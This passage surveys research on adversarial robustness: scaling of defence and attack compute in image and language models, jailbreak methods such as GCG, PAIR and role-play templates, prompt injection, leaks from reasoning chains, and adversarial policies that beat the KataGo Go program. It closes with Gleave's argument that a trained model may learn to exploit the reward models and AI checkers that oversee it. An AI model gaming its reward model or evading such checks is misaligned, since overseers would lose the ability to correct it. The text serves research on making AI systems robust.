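Robustness has been measured longest on CIFAR-10, against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 is 44% accurate, while the best network by 2023 was 71% accurate. Many of the leading networks were very large, and industrial laboratories trained them with large computing budgets.

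Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how long computing power could keep driving these gains. They adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the training loss, the number of attack steps per picture, and whether the training data included a million synthetic pictures. Then they took the best network at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

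$$\text{accuracy under attack} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise a network from 71% to about 72.7%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 150,000 times the compute. The exponent is rounded and the networks covered only a hundredfold range of compute, so that figure illustrates how flat the curve is and isn't a forecast. The synthetic images, the training loss and the number of parameters were the best predictors of robustness. Once the synthetic images were included, the choice of loss mattered less and network size mattered more.

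A curve of this form has no ceiling, so it cannot show whether enough compute would eventually solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a formula that allows for one:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ does not. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on up to 100 million synthetic images. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, because poor images limit the benefit of more data.

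The fit showed that earlier record-holders had used their compute inefficiently. With good synthetic data, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. By doing this, Bartoldson and colleagues gained a percentage point with the same training compute as the previous leader and a network a third the size. They then increased the compute to over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, used 300 million synthetic images, and reached 74%.

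The same fit predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting near it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times what the 74% network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the leading processors in 2024 would need 3,000 years to do this.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool the team's best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. About one altered picture in ten no longer fitted its label. For example, one labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels square, and changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels is sometimes enough to change the correct label. The usual perturbation set is therefore slightly too large, and a classifier that agreed with people would still misclassify some of the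 benchmark's pictures.

This brings the target closer, but 74% is still far below 90%. The comparison also favours people, because the attack searched only for the network's mistakes.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an ImageNet network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2024, with about a billion parameters and about 5 billion training examples. It correctly classifies 83.9% of unaltered pictures and 71% when AutoAttack may change each pixel by up to 4 levels. The latter figure is more than 10 percentage points better than earlier work. Scaling up the network and the data together clearly helped, even though the network is well below the 10 to 100 billion parameters that the universal law loosely suggested. These were leading results in 2024, and later networks may have passed them. Still, both networks get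 more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, after a decade in which ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has come close to 100%.

### Larger language models without special training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how size affects robustness in language models. It used ten sizes of Pythia, a set of open research models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. It also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

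Most of the experiments turned these models into classifiers. The six classification tasks included detecting spam emails, telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), and judging which of two replies was more harmless. In two artificial tasks, the models judged whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. Howe and colleagues preferred classification because wrong answers are clear and even tiny models can do most of the tasks. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack, so weak models did not look fragile merely because they were inaccurate. A seventh task measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

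All three attacks add a short string to the end of the text. One repeatedly tries random strings. BEAST builds the string piece by piece, using only the model's outputs. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's weights to find the most damaging substitutions.

On IMDB, size alone greatly improved robustness. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Size seemed to help Qwen2.5 somewhat on IMDB and on the harmlessness task, but not on Spam. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal these differences, since the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models were both at least 99.5% accurate on Spam.

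On the refusal task, robustness improved steadily with model size. But those chat models, unlike the classifiers, had been through safety training, so the result doesn't show that large models are naturally robust. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from safety training, which fits what they found when they trained the classifiers against attacks.

Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, for every attack and nearly every model size. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to break, but larger Qwen2.5 models took about as many steps as small ones. Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 models therefore took more compute only because each step involves running a bigger model.

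### Adversarial training and the offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

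Howe and colleagues found that larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the larger models used more in total.

To compare attack with defence, they fixed the attack success rate at 2% and asked how much compute the attacker needs to reach it after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results for each model lie close to a straight line, so that

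$$\text{attack compute} = k \times (\text{defence compute})^{s},$$

where $s$ is the slope. If $s$ is 1, a defender who doubles their spending forces the attacker to double theirs. For every Pythia model on the Spam task, $s$ was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attacker spend only 10 times as much. At any one model size, then, the attacker gains when both sides scale up together.

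Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defence might eventually win, because $k$ rises with model size. Their lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, meaning that the attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. Suppose again that $s$ is 0.5 and the defender uses ten times as much compute. On the same model, the attacker then needs 3.2 times as much. If the defender also moves to a larger model with four times the $k$, the attacker needs about 13 times as much, a larger increase than the defender's. Whether defence wins depends on $k$ continuing to rise beyond the sizes they tested.

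The slope measures how fast each side's compute needs grow, but not which side needs more. A defender runs adversarial training once, while an attacker using GCG in this way has to run a new attack for every message. On Spam, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models with 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining, the general training on a large body of text that comes first. This cut the success rate of an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute per message from 50% to less than 10%. Ten such attacks use as much compute as the whole defence. The compute would be a burden for a spammer who needs a new string for every email, but not for someone who needs to get one message past a filter.

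### How the cost of defence grows with size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used data published by Howe and colleagues to estimate how quickly the resources needed for defence grow. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

One experiment used Pythia models in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each size, it measured the total compute spent on adversarial training until the GCG attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The model also had to stay within that limit at the next check and lose no more than two points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. On the Spam task, the compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

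A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs $10^{0.60}$, or about four, times as much defence compute (2.6 or 6.0 times at the ends of the interval). All the Pythia models used the same amount of pretraining text, so ten times the parameters also means ten times the pretraining compute. Defence compute as a share of pretraining compute therefore falls to about 0.4 of its former value. Across the whole range, a 340-fold increase in size raised defence compute about 33-fold and cut its share from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

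The same data support both the description "less compute-efficient" and Canale's verdict that "scaling helps". The larger model needs only about 0.38 times as many training examples, but each example takes about ten times as much compute to process and attack, so the total compute is nearly four times as large. This is worse for a defender with a fixed compute budget, but if the budget grows in proportion to the model, training takes up a smaller share of it.

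The other three tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Defence compute for ten times the parameters | Its share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times | 0.40 of former value |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times | 0.31 |
| Password match | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times | 0.25 |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times | 0.22 |

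Canale counts the word-length result as undetermined, because the interval becomes too wide once he allows for having run several analyses.

His estimate also helps to explain why the lines for larger models move up and to the left. Every model faced 128 steps of GCG per example. The compute needed for a step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so attacking a model ten times larger with the same 128 steps takes ten times as much compute. The defender's compute has to increase only fourfold to withstand them. But the attacker's extra compute comes entirely from running a larger model, which an attacker may be able to avoid.

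The exponent may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, to keep the compute roughly equal, and they strengthened the training attack gradually over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer training against weak attacks, which probably inflated their compute figures and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent is 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to settle the question.

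Canale also proves that if the true cost is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate the growth for large ones. For example, suppose the cost is $N^{0.5} + 0.01\,N^{1.2}$, with $N$ measured in multiples of the smallest model. At $N = 1$ the second term adds 1%. At $N = 100$ the terms are 10 and 2.5, and at $N = 10{,}000$ they are 100 and 631. A researcher who tested models only up to $N = 100$ would therefore underestimate the cost at 10,000, where the second term is larger. The Spam data curve upwards slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

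The exponent is also specific to one training method. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings, the success rate of GCG never fell to 10% at any model size, and it was 15% to 35% even against the most robust checkpoints.

### What it costs to attack a larger model

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) applies similar accounting to jailbreaks of chat models. Studies usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, but an attempt with one method may take many times the compute of an attempt with another. The paper instead plots how the share of harmful requests that have succeeded grows with the total compute the attacker has used. It calls this a risk-compute curve and summarises it by the compute needed for half of the requests to succeed.

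They tested Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request. Besides GCG they used PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and a set of ready-made templates such as role-play. Costs are in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Cost at 0.5 billion parameters | At 3 billion | At 7 billion | Success within ten steps, smallest and largest model |
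|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 174 | 400 | 99%, 73% |
| PAIR | 16 | 34 | 39 | 99%, 97% |
| Templates | 8 | 13 | 23 | 99%, 94% |

When model size increased roughly 15-fold, GCG needed 20 times as many resources, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as many. An attacker who can choose between them will use the templates, so the increase for GCG offers little protection in practice.

The twentyfold increase in attack compute also comes mostly from the larger model's size rather than from greater resistance. Each step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, so the compute needed rises almost in proportion to the model's size. A model 15 times larger would take about 15 times as much compute to attack even if it were no harder to fool. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the extra steps, in line with the Qwen2.5 results of Howe and colleagues. Attack success within ten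 steps fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was more resistant, but by much less than a factor of 20.

An attacker can also develop an attack without running the large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times its size. The strings worked on 15% of the requests. More searching on the small model did not raise this rate much, but 15% is far too high for a filter that has to stop nearly everything.

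How a developer trained a model mattered at least as much as its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of its training. The templates succeeded within ten steps on every request to the version that had only been pretrained. The success rate fell to 50% after the model had learned from example conversations, then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and to 90% after a last stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The last two stages therefore undid most of the protection that the example conversations had provided.

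Extra safety training can also have uneven effects. When Qwen3-4B's developers trained a version of it further to resist harmful requests, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to safety training on natural-language attacks, which do not resemble the strings GCG produces.

These comparisons use only three model sizes, and an 8-billion-parameter language model classified the replies as harmful or harmless. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular model's defences, so the resources listed in the table are upper limits on what a more skilful attacker would need.

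### Longer reasoning before the answer

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. A user or developer can make the chain longer without retraining the model. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a longer chain makes the model harder to attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models, and gave them no adversarial training for these tasks.

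In one set of experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers hid instructions in web pages that the model read to answer factual questions. Longer reasoning also tends to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, which adversarial training usually lowers somewhat.

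More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that rewrote requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues explain that it often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for general information on the same subject, which the model's rules allowed. The grading program counted the reply as a success for the attacker because it was still relevant to the original request. They regard this as a mismatch between two definitions of harm rather than a failure of robustness. That may be right, but applying the rules more carefully will not provide a guarantee if the developer cannot say exactly what the model must refuse.

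They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning and then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
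| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning doubled the effort a person needed. With only 20 successes at each level, the differences between the middle levels are probably noise. Twenty-three attempts still take an afternoon at most, and a fifth of the prompts that succeeded elsewhere worked without further effort.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview mostly resisted it. Developers can watch for this because an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to detect.

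### Reasoning about altered images

Longer reasoning gave only limited protection against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using photographs altered to fool other companies' models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate for this model fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning. They suggest that reasoning only helps a model that can already make sense of the altered input, because longer reasoning won't correct an error made in processing the image. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, and it predicts that models with adversarial training should gain more from extra reasoning than models without it.

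One study compared three related vision-language models: LLaVA, with no adversarial training, FARE, with a little, and Delta2, with a great deal. In one test, an attacker with access to the model's weights altered a picture of a ball until the model called it a cube. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt describing the round ball and telling the model to trust the text, then repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of making the model compute more. Across several such tests in which the attacker could make large changes to the image, five repetitions raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE, and from 25 to 63 for Delta2. When the attacker was limited to changes a quarter as large, closer to those in FARE's training, repetition also helped FARE more, raising the number of steps from 19 to 27.

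When the attack on Delta2 succeeded, the altered picture actually contained something like a cube. This is similar to the CIFAR-10 pictures that stopped looking like horses. Against a sufficiently robust model, an attacker may have to change what the picture shows, and it is then debatable whether the model has made a mistake.

In a second test, the models classified 200 altered photographs with and without a written chain of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit only for FARE and Delta2, but LLaVA's gain would also have been significant at the usual, less strict threshold. This test therefore supports the hypothesis less firmly than the first.

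Model size did not substitute for adversarial training. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 63.5% on unaltered photographs and 27% on altered ones, or 27.5% with reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 57% to 13%. Delta2, a much smaller model, scored 62% on both unaltered and altered photographs, but it answered an easier version of the question with fewer possible answers.

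### When longer reasoning hurts

A chain of reasoning can itself leak something harmful. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and forced them to reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. Judging only the final answers, they got much the same results as Zaremba and colleagues. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

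The trend reversed when they judged the chain of reasoning instead. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with the shortest chains to below 20% with the longest. Robustness to secret extraction also fell sharply. Robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across models.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability. If each token carries at least a chance $p$ of revealing something it should not, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

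$$1 - (1-p)^{L}.$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the chance of a leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In a real model the risk varies from token to token, but the chance of a leak can never fall as the chain gets longer.

How much this matters depends on who can see the chain and what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password succeeds if it appears anywhere in a chain they can see, even if the final answer leaves it out. But if the attacker wants the model to send an email, no harm is done when the model repeats the injected instruction in its chain and then rejects it. The fall from 90% to below 20% therefore overstates the practical danger of prompt injection, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They note that many companies hide the chain from users, but argue that this is not a complete solution. Attackers can sometimes get a model to reconstruct hidden reasoning,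 and a model that calls tools while it reasons can act on a bad instruction before it reaches its final answer.

### From small classifiers to deployed systems

The language models in the adversarial-training experiments had at most 11.6 billion parameters, and those behind the 0.60 exponent had at most 2.6 billion. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading assistants, but these assistants are almost certainly much larger, and nobody has measured the same trends in models of that size. If the trends continued, defence would take less compute than attack once models were large enough. They may not continue, because in the experiments on size alone the trend varied considerably between two simple tasks.

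Results on classification tasks are easy to interpret and directly relevant to the filters that developers place around a language model, many of which are classifiers. They are less relevant to the assistant itself. A spam filter has one right answer for each email, but the experiments on harmful requests ran into disagreements about what counts as harm. More reasoning helped mainly where the rule was clear.

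The range of attacks tested is a more serious limit. Howe and colleagues trained their models to resist adversarial strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed elsewhere. When the string came about 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost much of it. This is some evidence that larger models generalise better from the attacks in their training. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size, even though moving the string there is about the simplest variation an attacker could try. Every curve in these studies describes the best attack the researchers tried, and a more efficient search would reduce the compute an attacker needs at every model size.

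The experiments also targeted attack success rates far higher than safety-critical uses can tolerate. Howe and colleagues drew their slopes for a rate of 2%, and Canale estimated his exponent for 10%. He obtained similar exponents for 5% and 20%, but the resources needed for defence could grow quite differently as the target rate falls to what safety-critical uses need. The tests were also too small to establish such low rates. Each used 500 examples, and even if every attack had failed, the result would show only that this particular attack succeeds less than about 0.6% of the time.

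## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they suggest about stronger AI

None of these experiments on scale used a system that is far better than every person at its task. The best Go programs have been that good for years, so attacking them directly tests whether superhuman skill brings robustness.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The board allows about $10^{172}$ positions, so no program can play perfectly by checking them all.

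### How KataGo plays

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search then tries the plausible moves and the replies to them, and runs the network again on the resulting positions. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

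KataGo learned by playing against itself, choosing moves with a neural network and a search that corrected some of the network's mistakes. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, and the cycle repeated with the improved network.

Self-play resembles adversarial training, because each side learns to exploit the other's errors. Idealised versions provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo was trained by self-play, so it looked like an unusually hard target.

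### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo stayed fixed throughout. The adversary began with random weights and learned from games against KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

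Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

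Repeating the training against the patched program produced the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

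At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the cyclic adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, which people can exploit too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

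Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with another program's network. Human players have since beaten several programs with the attack.

David Wu thinks the network has learned rules of thumb for judging whether a surrounded group will survive. These rules work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in the training games. He says people also misjudge some looped shapes at first but usually learn quickly once someone explains the idea.

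### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates at different levels of search by the defender. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at 64 visits or more, so most of these games were against superhuman opponents. The compute column shows the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defender's. The figure for the original attack is 10% instead of 14% because the paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

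| Defender | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | | 97% | |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 13% | | 47% | |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 13% | | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | | |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 9% | | 75% | 56% |
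| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" | 5% | 81% | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | | | 78% |

David Wu made the first defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But Tseng and colleagues found that training the adversary further against the defended program brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, with a slight variation on the old strategy. The further training took 8% as much compute as the defence.

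David Wu added positions from two of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 version. The adversaries' win rates against KataGo at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75% as defensive training continued. A year of extra training clearly did not stop the attack from working, though the win rates come from different adversaries and so don't show that KataGo was getting weaker.

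The gift attack exploited a new kind of fault, which training against looped groups had done nothing to fix. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one back in the same place. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary revives a group that had been lost. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

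Tseng and colleagues' second defence ran for nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary, a far higher share than David Wu had used. It soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained on, and the final version could still beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

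The researchers then trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Its "atari" attack, named after the Go term for a threat to capture on the next move, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore gave some protection when the defender had more time to search.

The hardening also made KataGo weaker. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of games against the version that had been through the nine rounds. A perfect Go player would be both the strongest and impossible to exploit, so Go has no built-in conflict between strength and robustness like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The loss of strength must therefore come from the training method or the amount of training.

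The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudged a ring stretching across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. By their estimate, it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, though this adversary had used more compute than the defender, so the result is little evidence of how much compute an attack needs. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Changing to this transformer therefore did not remove the weakness.

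Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may help more. When Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. Those games were a fixed test, however, and KataGo had also resisted fixed attacks before new ones beat it. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network was highly vulnerable even though it was trained on a million human games rather than through self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect causes the weakness. This suggests that the shortage of looped groups in the training games matters at least as much as self-play.

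KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. In his interview, David Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved", because there are far too many possible combinations of looped groups and capturing races to cover with examples.

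### What it means for a player to be robust

A Go program has no set of allowed perturbations like an image classifier's, because the opponent may make any legal move. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three definitions of robustness, which they intend for other kinds of AI agent as well.

A system is human-robust if it never makes a serious mistake that an ordinarily skilled person would have avoided. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand individual decisions to such a person. The system fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. Every defended version of KataGo failed, because an amateur would have captured the small group inside the ring or kept the two stones.

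Training-compute robustness is the cost of building a successful attacker. For a program $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\left\{\,\text{training compute of } \pi' : \Pr[\pi' \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\,\right\},$$

where $\pi'$ may use no more compute per move than $\pi$. At $p = 0.5$, this can never exceed the compute that went into $\pi$ itself, because an attacker could train an identical program and win half the games. The May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary with 9% of its training compute, so its robustness at that level of search is at most 9% of its own training.

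A guarantee requires a lower bound on the resources needed for any successful attack, but experiments like these can only provide upper bounds.

The last definition, inference-compute robustness, measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had a program with increasing amounts of search play a copy of itself with a fixed amount. If the program's results improve much more slowly against an attacker than against the copy, extra search does little to fix the weakness. By this measure, the defended programs did fairly well against the gift and atari attacks, but not against the strongest cyclic attacks.

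A program can be robust by one definition and not by another. The atari attack poses little threat to a developer who always runs the hardened KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though the program still makes mistakes that no amateur would. For a safety case, the resources an attack requires and the effect of extra thinking time are probably more useful measures than the comparison with people, because an attacker cares only about whether the attack works.

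### The argument that stronger AI will inherit the weakness

Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, uses the first Go results in a broader argument about future AI. Gleave managed both Go projects. His argument has four premises:

1. Every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task can be exploited by an attacker with moderate resources.
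2. Neither superhuman skill nor generality removes the weakness on its own. KataGo has the first, language models have the second, and attackers have beaten both.
3. Without new ideas about robustness, more capable systems will therefore remain exploitable.
4. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use other AI systems to train it or check it, and these helpers will be exploitable too.

Gleave concludes that many of these plans will fail because the main system will learn to exploit its helpers, even without a human attacker. A common training method uses a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score the main model's answers, and adjusts the main model to raise its score. If the scoring model gives high scores to some bad answers, the main model will tend to learn to give those answers. Gleave notes that scoring models give high scores to gibberish, and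 that developers have to restrain training to keep the main model from producing it. He considers the risk lower when a helper only checks the finished system, especially if it examines the system's weights, which the system cannot directly control.

The first premise is the broadest, and Gleave presents it as a best guess. It has exceptions when a guarantee covers a small enough task. For example, verifiers have proved that small networks follow certain collision-avoidance rules, and Gleave similarly notes that a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by exhaustive calculation. The premise is more plausible for systems that handle open-ended inputs.

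The argument rests mainly on its third premise, and how well Go supports that premise depends on whether Go is an easy or a hard setting in which to make a system robust. Tseng and colleagues argue that it is easy. KataGo's average play is far above human level, its opponent has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and its training centers on beating an opponent. The researchers also had a clear target, since they already knew about the cyclic attack and could explain to a beginner how to stop it. If developers cannot make a system robust in these conditions, they should expect more trouble with an assistant that accepts any text. Wang and colleagues also cite a team that beat another Go program, a private copy of AlphaZero, whose design KataGo follows, in 65% of games at 800 visits.

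In other respects, Go may be a harder case than most. Wang and colleagues themselves say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program trained by self-play meets only opponents that share its blind spots, whereas language models learn from text by a great many people. Other training methods for games use a varied population of opponents or approximate an unexploitable strategy more directly, and some of these have reached expert level at StarCraft and Stratego. Nobody in the Go studies attacked a program trained in such a way.

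The adversaries also had the advantage of unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A general system might detect that it keeps losing in the same way, or that its opponent's moves make no sense, and change its approach. KataGo's search can't do this, because it uses the same faulty network to evaluate every position it reaches. Longer reasoning has helped language models resist adversarial inputs in some tests, though mainly where the rule they had to follow was clear.

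Learning during use might help a defender a great deal. In the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so if each successful attack is quickly repaired, the attacker has to run another compute-heavy search. This is the best reason for optimism in the Go results, and Tseng and colleagues suggest both generating attacks for training with less compute and updating defences in response to attackers. But the defender has to survive the first attack and recognise it as one. Losing a game of Go does no harm, whereas the first failure of a car or a weapons filter may do irreversible harm. Gleave adds that attackers can corrupt the training of a system that learns from its users.

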